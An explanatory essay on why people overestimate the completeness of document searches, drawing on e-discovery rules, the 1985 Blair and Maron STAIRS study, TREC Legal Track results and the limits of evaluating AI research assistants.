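# Judging whether a machine search is complete: why users overestimate it and how overseers can check

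## What a complete search is and why the searcher cannot see it

A search of a document collection is complete when it has found every document that bears on the question. Hardly any search of a large collection finds them all, so in practice people ask what share of the relevant documents it found. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, call this share recall. Lawyers who hand over company email in a lawsuit have worried about it for decades, as have medical researchers who try to gather every trial of a drug. It now also concerns anyone who asks an AI system to go through a literature and report what is there. All of them have to decide whether to rely on a set of results, usually without having seen the rest of the collection.

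A 2012 customer story from kCura, a legal software company, shows how the decision can go wrong. A team reviewing documents for lawyers rechecked some of those classed as not relevant and reclassified only 2 percent of them as relevant. The team then "felt confident we had identified all potentially responsive documents". Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, quote the story as an example of a typical mistake. A small example shows why the team's conclusion doesn't follow from an error rate of 2 percent, even though that rate sounds good.

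### Ten thousand documents

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. A search returns 25 documents, and 20 of the 25 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Left out | 80 | 9,895 | 9,975 |
| Whole collection | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 1%. The 9,975 documents that the search left out form the discard pile. Lawyers often call it the null set, though some sources use that name only for documents that no person ever looked at. One such source is *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS,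 an association of e-discovery specialists. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is relevant, here 80 out of 9,975, or about 0.8%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes elusion as precision in the unreviewed documents and adds that mostly lawyers use the term.

The person who receives the 25 documents can measure precision by reading them all and counting the five bad ones. Recall has the same numerator, 20, but its denominator is the 100 relevant documents in the whole collection, and 80 of those are among documents nobody has read. The same list would have a recall of 91% if the collection held only 22 relevant documents, and 2% if it held 1,000. The reader would see the same 25 documents in every case and think equally well of them. *Information Retrieval*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore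 County, includes an exercise on this problem. Students see a ranked list of ten results with the relevant ones marked, are asked for its precision and recall, and then have to work out what information they lack.

Elusion can mislead for a related reason. Here it is only 0.8% even though the search missed four fifths of the relevant documents, mainly because relevant documents are rare in the collection. A search that returned nothing would have an elusion of 1%, since its discard pile would be the whole collection. The 2% in the kCura story is likewise compatible with both high and low recall. If the team had set aside 100,000 documents, it would have missed 2,000 relevant ones. Its recall would then be 91% if it had found 20,000 relevant documents, but 20% if it had found 500.

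People estimate recall even though they cannot see it. Perceived recall is the share of relevant items that the searcher, or the person relying on the search, believes the search found. It can differ greatly from actual recall. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) recounts a 1985 experiment in which lawyers estimated their own recall at around 75% when it was about 20%.

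Perfect recall is easy to reach if precision does not matter. A search that returns all 10,000 documents finds all 100 relevant ones, but its precision is 1% and someone still has to read the whole collection. It is much harder to find every relevant document while reading only a small part of the collection. The example also works only if reviewers agree on which 100 documents are relevant, and competent reviewers often disagree.

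### Where one good answer is enough

Low recall does no harm in much everyday searching. For someone who needs one clear explanation of a tax rule, 20 of the 100 relevant pages are more than enough. In an example from Oard and colleagues, a lawyer looking for precedents rarely wants to read more than a handful of cases, because that is enough to support an argument in a brief. But when the same lawyer requests evidence from the other side in a lawsuit, they ask for "any and all" documents on the subject. The two tasks can look alike on the screen, and a lawyer used to the first may bring the same habits to the second.

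Several kinds of work need high recall. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) lists legal disclosure, answering freedom of information requests, and systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a medical or scientific question before drawing a conclusion. It also lists building test collections, the sets of documents with known relevant items that researchers use to measure search systems. A patent attorney checking whether an invention is new also needs high recall, because one earlier patent can be enough to defeat the application.

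Safety checks and claims that something does not exist are the most vulnerable to missed documents. The claim "No study has reported this side effect" covers the whole collection, so a single missed document can make it false. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding each relevant document. If the collection holds one report of the side effect, the search will miss it four times out of five. If it holds five, and the search finds or misses each independently, it will still miss all five about one time in three. The real chance of missing all five is probably higher, since a query that misses one report because of its unusual wording will tend to miss others worded the same way. An empty result is therefore weak evidence of absence unless there is reason to think recall was high.

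### A duty to search in lawsuits

Much of the evidence on recall comes from lawsuits, because one party must search on behalf of an opponent. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes e-discovery as the process by which one party to a civil suit becomes entitled to relevant electronic evidence that another party holds. The requesting party describes what it wants. The producing party searches its own files and hands over what it finds, except privileged documents such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Oard and colleagues call the requesting side "blind" because it does not own the collection and cannot know what is in it.

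There are too many documents to read them all. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris*, the racketeering suit that the Justice Department brought against tobacco companies in 1999, the government had to search White House email. Oard and colleagues report that hand-built queries picked out 200,000 of the 18 million messages, and that 25 people then spent six months reading those. The queries excluded the other 17.8 million messages, about 99% of the collection.

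American courts can penalize an incomplete response to the request. Under Rule 37 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), a court asked to compel production must treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. If the court orders production, the party at fault normally pays the other side's expenses, and a party that disobeys the order can lose the case by default. Rule 26, in the official text from GovInfo (2011), requires a party to correct a response that it learns is materially incomplete. It also requires a signature on every response, usually a lawyer's, certifying that the response followed a reasonable inquiry. DLA Piper's *Rule 26(g) certification means more than guide and advise* (2020) reports a case in which a federal court in California sanctioned a lawyer for failing to oversee the client's search properly.

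The duty has limits. EDRM's *Rule 26* explains that since 2015 the rules have allowed discovery only in proportion to the needs of the case, taking into account the amount at stake and the cost of the search. Courts expect a reasonable search, not a perfect one. The rules set no minimum recall, so the parties must argue over whether a search found enough, and they need a way to measure how much it found.

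### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review (TAR), a person reads some documents and marks each as relevant or not. Software then learns what distinguishes the two groups, such as words that are common in one and rare in the other, and uses those differences to predict which unread documents are likely to be relevant.

In the older form, the person marks a training set, the software uses it to label or rank the entire collection, and reviewers then read the documents it identifies as probably relevant. The newer form, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software presents a batch of the unread documents it ranks most likely to be relevant, a reviewer marks them, and the software learns from the marks before choosing the next batch. This continues until the batches contain hardly anything relevant. Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate this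 second method, which is relevant to their comparisons of methods. Both forms save money by leaving most of the collection unread, so people can only infer what the discard pile contains.

Lawyers usually also discard documents before TAR begins, by narrowing the collection by keyword, date or whose files to include. Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks all too often ignore what this step removed. Suppose the keywords throw out 40 of the 100 relevant documents, and TAR then finds 54 of the remaining 60. The review can report a recall of 90%, although the search as a whole found only 54% of the relevant documents. Definitions of recall differ on whether to count the excluded documents, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows which collection it covers. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines for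 practitioners, defines recall against the narrowed set in its glossary and prescribes a separate check on the documents that the keywords excluded. This approach is defensible if somebody carries out the second check.

### AI research assistants

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that runs its own searches, reads the results and writes a report or list. *SearchArt* (2026) names OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Gemini Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher as prominent examples. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three tools, which search the web, fetch a page and stop the process. The assistant turns the user's question into a query, and the search tool returns a fixed number of top results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The assistant opens some of these pages, adds their contents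 to a pool of evidence and writes further queries. When it stops searching, it writes the report from the pool.

The discard pile is harder to obtain here than in a lawsuit. It includes the results that the assistant saw but did not open, those that ranked too low to appear in the short list, and all the pages that no query reached. A producing party knows how many emails it has, but nobody has a complete list of pages on the open web, so nobody can count the relevant ones or draw a fair sample of the rest.

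The usual ways of judging a finished report do not directly measure what the search missed. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* defines its scores for factual grounding and consistency across sources by comparing the report with the evidence pool, and its completeness score by comparing the report with the user's question. A relevant page that the assistant never collected does not directly enter any of these comparisons. A report can therefore be accurate, well sourced and responsive to every part of the question even if it rests on a fifth of the relevant literature. Its reader can see about as little of what was missed as the requesting party in a lawsuit, and has no signed certificate that anyone made a reasonable inquiry.

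### Samples and confidence intervals

Reading the whole discard pile would show how much a search missed but would defeat the purpose of searching by machine, so reviewers usually read a random sample of the pile. In a simple random sample, every possible set of documents of the chosen size has the same chance of selection. Taking every fiftieth document from a list does not produce a simple random sample, as the Future Society/IEEE guidelines point out, because two neighbours on the list can never appear together. Documents that a reviewer opens out of curiosity are even further from a random sample.

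The share of relevant documents in the sample serves as an estimate for the whole pile. Chance will make the estimate somewhat too high or too low, so a confidence interval puts a range around it. The guidelines give the example of a sample of 400 documents from a population of two million, in which 80 are relevant. The estimate is 20%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.1% to 23.9%. The 95% means that if one drew 100 such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. A larger sample narrows the interval, while a higher confidence level widens it, in this case to between 14.8% and 25.2% at the 99% level.

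People regularly mistake the confidence level for a measure of how good the search was. Grossman and Cormack quote a legal commentator who wrote that one can skip 80% or more of a collection "and still be 95% confident of finding every relevant document", which no sample could support. A valid estimate could put recall between 15% and 25% with 95% confidence, and the search would still be poor. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for a reviewer's mistakes in judging the sampled documents. In a discard pile like the one in the example, where fewer than one document in a hundred is relevant, a small sample will often contain no relevant documents even though the search missed 80 of them.

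## How far lawyers misjudged their own searches

The best-known measurement of perceived recall comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, in which lawyers put their recall at about 75% when it was about 20%. The experiment tested STAIRS, an IBM program that stored the text of documents and returned those containing the words a user specified. Users could combine words with AND, OR and NOT, or require two words to appear in the same sentence or side by side. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, and a large company was using it to defend itself in a lawsuit.

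*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case. San Francisco was suing the contractors that built the Bay Area's rapid transit system over cost overruns and missed deadlines, with $237 million at stake. The two sides settled shortly before the study, so its findings could not affect the outcome. According to Blair, the city settled partly because the defence had convinced it that their side had the better command of the documents. IBM was promoting STAIRS for large lawsuits and said its internal studies had shown recall of 80 to 90%. The company that paid for the test had other suits pending and wanted to keep using the system. Any pressure on the researchers therefore favoured a good result for STAIRS.

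### Searching until satisfied

The two lawyers who led the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew the case and had experience with STAIRS, turned the requests into queries and sent paper copies of the results to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, then either asked for more searching or stated in writing that he or she was satisfied with the results. The lawyers and paralegals could confer as often as they wished. Every request took several rounds, and many went through ten or more revisions of the query.

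The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. When they stated in writing that they were satisfied with a search, Blair and Maron took this as a judgment that it had found at least that share. Blair and Maron measured precision and recall only after receiving the statement.

They scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and to look for bias in the lawyers' ratings. Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches exceeded the lawyers' 75% mark. Half the searches had recall below 15%. In nine searches every document retrieved was relevant, but recall ranged from 2.8% to 18.9%.

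Average recall over all relevant documents could hide better recall for the important ones, so Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, calculated recall separately for the documents that the lawyers called vital and said they needed every one of. It averaged 48.2%, excluding 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the researchers' samples found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document in the collection, the average drops to 32.6%. The searches may have been better at finding vital documents than marginal ones, but on average they still missed at least half of the vital ones.

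### Counting what nobody had found

To measure recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. A random sample of the whole collection would have been nearly useless because relevant documents were so rare. In his 1996 article, Blair puts the usual number at 100 to 200 per request, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection. The researchers drew such a sample as a check, and it contained no missed relevant documents.

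The researchers looked instead where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a lawyer's final query required four terms, A, B, C and D, to appear together. The researchers asked for documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then for those with A, B and D but not C, and so on down to documents with only one of the four. Four terms can be present or absent in 16 combinations, which leaves 14 groups after excluding the original query and the documents with none of the terms. These groups don't overlap with each other or with what the lawyer had already seen. The researchers also widened the groups by adding synonyms to the terms.

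The researchers then sent random samples from these groups to the lawyer who had made the request. The assessment was blind because the lawyer believed the documents came from his or her own searches. The researchers used the share that the lawyer rated relevant to estimate how many relevant documents the groups contained.

Recall figures obtained this way are upper limits because they leave out any relevant documents outside the sampled groups. Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents and the samples suggested there were another 120 in the groups. Estimated recall would be 30 out of 150, or 20%. Blair and Maron wrote of the missed documents that they "may not have found even half of them". If the 120 were exactly half of the missed documents, true recall would be 30 out of 270, or 11%.

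The limit is an estimate, so on any single request the samples could by chance have made the number of missed documents look too large. Over 40 requests such errors should roughly cancel out. Careless ratings would be a more serious problem, because each sampled document that a lawyer wrongly rates as relevant represents many unsampled ones. The researchers tested for this by sending the lawyers some sets a second time, weeks or months later. The lawyers rated a few documents a grade lower, say satisfactory instead of vital, but none changed between relevant and irrelevant.

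The study took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few people have repeated it.

### Lawyers at the keyboard

Perhaps some of what the lawyers wanted was lost when paralegals turned their requests into queries. To test this, Blair and Maron chose five finished requests at random and asked the lawyer to search for the same material at the terminal without help. The lawyer decided what to type and when to stop.

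Average recall was 15.2% for the lawyers and 10.7% for the paralegals. The lawyers did better on three requests and worse on two. The difference was not statistically significant, but five requests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the lawyers. Removing the intermediary did not solve the problem, since the best of the lawyers' five searches reached only 26.4% recall, on a request whose earlier results the lawyer had already read and rated.

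### One lawsuit and two lawyers

Blair's 1986 article gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 percentage points either side of the 20% average recall. That interval reflects how much recall varied between requests but not how much lawyers vary, because the same two people wrote all 40 requests and decided when each search was done. One of them averaged 22.7% and the other 18.0%. A different pair might have been more or less suspicious of their results, and the data don't show how common the error was among lawyers.

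The researchers inferred the lawyers' belief that they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents from their declaring themselves satisfied, under a standard they had agreed to. Nobody asked them to estimate the recall of each search, and a busy lawyer might sign off on a request because it has become tedious. Lawyers sometimes remembered more relevant documents than a search had found, but Blair says they then kept searching and always finished believing they had at least 75%. They were also astonished when they learned the results, which suggests they had not knowingly signed off on poor searches.

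The experiment shows that capable people with a lot at stake and the freedom to keep searching can stop after finding a fifth of the relevant documents, believing they have found three quarters, and can do this on nearly every request. The paper attributes this mainly to the difficulty of guessing what words other people will use. The experiment doesn't establish a typical gap between perceived and actual recall, for lawyers or anyone else.

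The study also tested only one kind of tool. STAIRS matched words, and staff had typed in only selected portions of most documents, so 350,000 pages on paper became a little over 100,000 pages of text in the system. Searches may have missed some relevant documents because the passage that made them relevant was never entered. STAIRS did have a thesaurus, which an engineer had spent 18 months building at a cost of about $150,000, but using it turned up no relevant documents that ordinary word searches had missed. Later systems that learn from a reviewer's judgments, or that match meaning as well as words, work differently enough that their recall has to be measured separately rather than assumed to be 20%.

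### Was 20% a bad result?

The sharpest criticism came from Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist whose earlier work had favoured automatic text search. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he did not contest the measurements but argued that they were typical of working systems and represented "a high order of retrieval effectiveness". Three out of four documents that the lawyers received from the collection of 40,000 were useful, and many researchers or students would have been content with that.

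His main evidence was a 1960s test of Medlars, the National Library of Medicine's search service, whose articles specialists indexed by hand. The test used about 300 queries on more than 700,000 documents. With narrow queries, Medlars reached 19% recall at 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. With broad queries, it reached 89% recall at 20% precision, but the user had to look through 500 to 600 articles. Precision and recall usually trade off like this, so a single low recall figure may result more from narrow searching than from a poor system.

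Salton also objected that the STAIRS study had argued for human indexing without testing it. He cited a comparison on 44,000 NASA documents in which automatic searches of titles and abstracts reached 78% recall, against 56% for searches of index terms assigned by experts. This is a strong reply about indexing, but it fits less well with his claim that 20% recall is typical, since the NASA collection was about the same size as the one in the lawsuit. The older tests may have overstated recall, though. In 1986, Blair cited work by the information scientist Don Swanson, who argued that several of them, including the Medlars test, used biased methods to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed.

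Blair and Maron answered Salton point by point in a 1990 article in *Information Processing and Management*. In 1996 Blair argued that 20% recall was a best case for STAIRS. The lawyers and paralegals had spent a year choosing the documents for the database, so they were searching material they had all seen before. IBM thought them so skilled that it brought potential customers to watch them search. They did not improve during the test, which suggests that inexperience was not holding them back. Blair also cited a study by Daniel Dabney that found similarly poor recall in searches of court decisions, and unpublished tests by the legal database company Westlaw that also suggested poor recall.

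A more favourable study by Carol Tenopir is often contrasted with the STAIRS result. It compared four ways of searching fewer than 1,000 articles from the *Harvard Business Review*. It measured recall against the relevant articles that at least one of the four methods had found, so an article that all four missed did not count. Blair points out that this makes recall look higher than it would in a test that included a search for missed documents.

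Blair's claim of a best case is convincing for the searchers but weaker for the collection. He concedes that word searches should work better on newspaper articles, where reporters take care to give full names and dates, than on the letters and minutes of a company in trouble.

The dispute was about whether 20% recall is poor for a search system and whether human indexers would do better. Salton granted that these lawyers needed higher recall, and he did not discuss their belief that they had achieved it. His argument, if correct, makes that belief more worrying. A Medlars user who chose a narrow search and got a fifth of the literature may have had all they wanted, but the lawyers wanted most of the documents and did not know they had the results of a narrow search. If such searches ordinarily find 20%, many other people who assume they have found most of what exists will be wrong too.

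### Keyword queries at TREC

Later tests, in which other lawyers wrote keyword queries for other documents, give some idea of whether the STAIRS result was a fluke. They were part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event sponsored by NIST, the US standards institute, where research groups test search methods on shared collections. Baron, a lawyer at the National Archives, traces TREC's Legal Track to the search of White House email for the tobacco litigation, after which he found little research on which search methods work best for lawyers. The track began in 2006, and its keyword tests used nearly seven million scanned documents that tobacco companies had released.

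Volunteers wrote fictional lawsuits with requests for documents, and for each request two lawyers played the opposing sides and negotiated a query. Oard and colleagues describe a negotiation over a request for scientific studies on the health effects of indoor air quality. The defendant offered documents with the phrase "health effect" within ten words of "air quality". The plaintiff wanted any document that contained a word such as "science", "study" or "research" together with either "air quality" or "health". They settled on documents that contained one of the science words and had "air quality" within 15 words of "health". Many lawyers at the time were less careful and made up a list of keywords without consulting the other side.

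In 2006 the final queries matched on average less than half of the relevant documents, according to an analysis by Stephen Tomlinson in NIST's *Proceedings*. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the organisers had looked for relevant documents mainly among the top 100 results from each of six research groups, and early experiments with sampling suggested that this missed many. When they sampled far more deeply in 2007, average recall was no more than 22%, with precision of 29%.

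The 2008 results show what happened to recall during the bargaining. Oard, Hedin and colleagues (2008), in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, give these averages over 26 requests:

| Query | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's opening offer | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| First agreement | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

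Recall of the final query ranged from 0.1% on one request to 88% on another. It averaged 33% for documents the assessors marked as highly relevant. Even the plaintiff's broad query, which returned an average of about 220,000 documents per request, found fewer than half the relevant documents.

The fall from 33% to 24% was partly due to the organisers' rules, which limited a final query to 100,000 documents. Six of the requests had more relevant documents than that. The largest had an estimated 658,000, so no permitted query could have achieved more than about 15% recall on it. The 33% is therefore a fairer measure of what the lawyers agreed to without the limit. Scanning errors would also have lowered recall, since a query can't match a word the scanner garbled.

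In 2009 the track reused ten requests from earlier years with new assessors. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, report that average recall of the negotiated queries was 4% by the new judgments, compared with 17% by the old ones. The same queries matched nearly the same estimated number of relevant documents, but the estimated number of relevant documents in the whole collection had almost doubled.

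One request had 95 relevant documents in the whole collection by the old judgments and 26,404 by the new ones, and its recall fell from 89% to 2%. Nearly all of the increase came from three sampled documents that assessors had marked relevant, each of which stood for about 8,000 others. The organisers looked at the three and thought all of them had been marked relevant by mistake. They suspect that similar mistakes made the 4% average too low. The 17% figure is probably closer to the truth, though for most of the ten requests it rests on judgments that did not sample the entire collection.

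Without the unreliable figures for 2006 and the 4%, the final queries averaged between 17% and 24% recall. That is close to the 20% in the STAIRS study, though the match is partly luck because results were capped and the methods differed. It is still reasonable to conclude that low recall was not peculiar to STAIRS or to the two lawyers who used it. TREC does not confirm that lawyers overestimate their recall, however, because its reports don't include the negotiating lawyers' estimates of how much their queries would find.

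High recall was achievable. In a separate part of the 2009 track, eleven teams searched email from the bankrupt energy company Enron by any method they liked. They could revise their searches and spend up to ten hours questioning the lawyer who decided what counted as relevant. Hedin and colleagues estimate that five of the 24 sets of results submitted had recall of 70% or more, and that four of those five also had precision of at least 70%. On one request, the best team reached 87% recall, while another submission reached only 3%.

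## Why an incomplete search looks complete

The STAIRS lawyers' mistake is easy to make in any large collection. Some features of ordinary searching lower recall, others hide that it is low, and narrowing a query does both.

### The fallacy of abundance

In 1960 the information scientist Don Swanson used the term "fallacy of abundance" for researchers' mistaken assumption that a library search will turn up whatever they have missed. In a passage that Blair quotes, Swanson says that finding so much on a subject "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". The researcher has a satisfying amount of material and cannot compare it with what the search missed.

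Finding relevant documents is weak evidence that a search is complete. Blair credits Swanson with the observation that, in a large collection, it is hard to write a reasonable query that returns nothing relevant. Good and bad searches therefore both tend to find something. Finding more documents may even mean that more are missing. Suppose two searches each have a recall of 20%, and one finds 20 relevant documents while the other finds 200. The first has missed 80 and the second 800, but the second searcher will probably feel more confident.

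Swanson was open to searching by machine. CLIR's *Automatic Indexing* (2020) describes the $68,216 grant that paid for his research on whether computers could recognise the meaning of words and assign subject headings. Blair and Maron report that he found computer searches of full text significantly better than human indexing, but they note that his test collection, like Salton's, held fewer than 760 documents. Researchers can read a collection of that size from end to end, so they are unlikely to mistake a large number of results for a complete search.

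The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used the fallacy to explain why people were so pleased with Google, as Weinberger recounts in *Knowledge abundance*. Dreyfus thought that if 100 pages were relevant, a search engine would be doing well to include 30 of them in a list of 100 results. Weinberger replied that people rarely need all the relevant information, or even the best of it, and can always search again. That is a fair answer when one good page is enough, but when more are needed, a second search with a similar query may return much the same pages.

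### Clean results

Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers mistook high precision for high recall because they saw so few irrelevant documents. To test this, the researchers looked at the requests where a lawyer had been satisfied with the first set of documents. Precision averaged 85.4% on those requests, compared with 79% on all requests. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not confirm the idea.

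The comparison was weak, however, because the 79% includes the requests that produced the 85.4%. The paper also gives an average precision of 62.1% for requests that needed substantial revision, about 30% of the total. If 11 of the 40 requests were in this group and the other 29 averaged 85.4%, the overall average comes to 79%, so the two groups probably make up the whole set. Comparing them directly would show a gap of 23 points instead of six, which would probably have been statistically significant given how widely precision varied between requests. On the same assumption, recall averaged about 18.5% for the searches that lawyers accepted at once and 23.9% for those they sent back, so they were not quicker to accept the more complete results.

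Even a significant gap in precision would have had two possible explanations. The lawyers may have taken a lack of irrelevant documents as a sign that the search was complete, or they may have sent some sets back simply because those sets were full of irrelevant documents.

Some evidence, however, suggests that some users care about completeness and do not treat a list with few irrelevant results as enough. In *The relevance of recall and precision in user evaluation*, Su (1994) studied 40 people at a university who had their own research questions and worked with six professional searchers. Su compared 20 measures with each person's judgment of how successful the search had been. Judged success correlated significantly with satisfaction with the completeness of the results, but not with precision. Su did not test absolute recall, so we cannot tell from the study whether the people who thought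 their results were complete were right.

### Recognising and remembering

The lawyers judged the documents they were shown very consistently, but noticing that a document is missing takes a different ability, because the searcher has to remember, without a prompt, what ought to be there.

People are much better at recognising things than at recalling them, which is how Blair and Maron explain why the lawyers were not more suspicious. The lawyers and paralegals had seen every document before, but there were too many to remember. Blair says in his 1996 article that they remembered the gist of what they had read, but not how many documents there were on a point or which words distinguished those documents from the rest. They could therefore check each document the search returned, but had no list of relevant documents that would show them what was missing.

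Searchers may also lower their standard of relevance when they haven't found anything better. Gauch (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Searching in Full Text*, asked 12 computer science students to find about ten relevant passages on each of several questions in a draft textbook of 188,000 words. They could stop when they were satisfied that they had found all they could. Searching without assistance, they marked 76% of the passages in their final results as relevant, but only 53% were on Gauch's standard list. Their recall was 36%.

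Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since students could mark a passage "somewhat relevant" while Gauch's list contained only passages that at least one student had called very relevant. Gauch also suggests that some students failed to find the truly relevant passages and thought they had the best available. This is plausible, but Gauch didn't ask them how much of the relevant material they thought they had found. The 36% is probably also too high because, as in Tenopir's study, items that everyone missed did not count.

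### Other people's words

Many of the documents the lawyers missed used words the lawyers had not thought of. For one request about an accident, the queries combined the word "accident" with the names of people and things involved. Blair and Maron later found relevant documents that called the accident an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. One writer referred to "the subject of your last letter". The minutes of a meeting about the accident opened with "We all know why we're here". Some documents discussed only the technical cause, and others could not mention the accident because they were written before it happened.

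The choice of word depended partly on who was writing. Critics wrote "accident", while people who had been involved and might be to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". A search for "accident" therefore gives results biased towards the critics' account. It tends to miss letters from the people responsible, which may be the ones a lawyer or safety investigator most wants to read.

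On another request, the researchers found that one system appeared in the collection under several names. The lawyers' key phrase was "trap correction", but some documents used "wire warp" and others "shunt correction system". The system's inventor, Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method" in his own documents. A search for that phrase led to more documents, which showed that another city had tested the system under the name "air truck". The researchers stopped after more than 40 hours of searching because they had run out of time, so there may have been more names to find.

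The same thing happened on other requests. On one, the lawyers' side had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. On another, they added 44 terms and combinations to the original four. Some relevant documents mentioned only specific items rather than the category used in the query. Documents about "steel quantity" gave only the numbers of girders, beams and frames, and those about "nonexpendable components" listed some of the hundreds of components by name. A search for "gauge" would also miss documents that spelled it only as "guage".

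STAIRS's thesaurus could not bridge such gaps. Blair explains that it linked related engineering terms, but the lawyers needed the different ways people talked about the legal issues, which were hard to predict. A system that matches meaning might connect "accident" with "incident", but it is much less likely to connect "trap correction" with "air truck" unless some document mentions both.

A wrong guess about vocabulary is also hard to notice. Every document that a word search returns contains the searcher's words, so those words look like the normal way to discuss the subject. Someone who has read 50 documents that all say "the accident" has little reason to wonder whether other documents use a different term.

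### What each extra word costs

STAIRS users combined several words in one query because many words returned more than 10,000 documents when used alone, far too many to read. The searcher therefore required a second word, then perhaps a third. Queries with four or five required terms were not uncommon in the study. Each added term shortens the list but also removes any relevant documents that lack it.

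Blair and Maron estimate the loss by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a certain word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it. For a second word, the figures are 50% and 60%. The chance that the searcher uses both words and that a given relevant document contains both is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%. A five-word query involves ten such probabilities. The chance is then 2.8% if each probability is 0.7, and about 0.1%, or one relevant document in a thousand, if each is 0.5, which Blair and Maron consider more realistic.

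The paper calls these figures recall, but they are the chance that a searcher thinks of one particular combination of words and that the combination works. They understate recall because a searcher who doesn't think of the second word counts as finding nothing, although in practice he or she would search on the first word alone or try a different one. Once somebody has written the query, recall depends only on the words in the documents. For the two words in the example, it is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The following table shows how many of 100 relevant documents a single query would find as the searcher adds requirements.

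| Words the query requires | Found, if each word is in 70% of relevant documents | Found, if each word is in 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 | 34 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 17 | 3 |

All these calculations assume that a relevant document containing one of the words is no more or less likely to contain another. In practice, a report that gives one of the names connected with an accident is more likely to give the others, and such clustering raises recall. The five-word query would find 70 documents if the same 70 contained all five words, but it could find none if the words tended not to appear together. The percentages are therefore only rough. Even without the assumption, though, requiring another word can never raise recall, because it can't add a document to the results.

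Narrowing a search feels like progress because the list becomes shorter and cleaner. A well-chosen extra word removes a larger share of the irrelevant documents than of the relevant ones, so precision rises while recall falls. The searcher stops when the list is short enough to read. How much narrowing this takes depends on the size of the collection and the searcher's patience, not on how many relevant documents remain. Blair and Maron argue that this is why recall tends to fall as collections grow, and that good results on a few hundred documents are a poor guide to searches of 40,000.

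### The same documents again

A searcher can make up for narrow queries by running many of them. After a while, new queries return mostly documents the searcher has already seen. This repetition sometimes means that little is left to find, as the searcher will naturally conclude, but some of it comes from the queries themselves. If the first query required words A, B and C, a broader query for A and B must return every document that the first one did. Queries that look quite different can also return many of the same documents if they all require the same name or the same word for the subject.

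Biologists use a similar idea to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Hoenkamp and Van Vugt (2001) mention in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction* that they were investigating this technique as a way to estimate recall. Suppose one query finds 40 relevant documents and a second also finds 40, of which 36 are the same. The second query found 90% of the first query's documents. If it also found 90% of all the relevant documents, there are about 44 in the collection. The two queries together found 44, so the search looks complete.

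Suppose both queries required the word "accident", and another 100 relevant documents use "difficulty" instead. The overlap would be just as large, but recall would be 44 out of 144, or 31%. The estimate works only if the second query is as likely to find a document the first missed as one the first found. It fails here because neither query could find the documents that use "difficulty".

Searches by different people can overlap far less. In 1990 McKibbon, Haynes and colleagues reported a comparison of searches in MEDLINE, the main database of medical articles. For each of 104 questions that newly trained clinicians had searched, an experienced clinician and a librarian searched again. Only 20% of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of the three searches, so the average search found between 40% and 47% of the relevant articles that the three found together, and a smaller share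 of all relevant articles if all three missed some. The librarians had better recall than the novices and about the same as the experienced clinicians. A clinician who repeated a search with small changes might have kept finding the same articles, with no sign of the ones a colleague would have found.

A query that finds nothing new can mislead in the same way. Blair describes researchers who try a few queries to look for missed documents, find none and decide that few exist. They assume that finding documents is straightforward, so they don't consider that the new queries may have been as badly worded as the old ones. He wrote this about people who evaluate search systems, but a searcher making a last check before stopping can make the same mistake.

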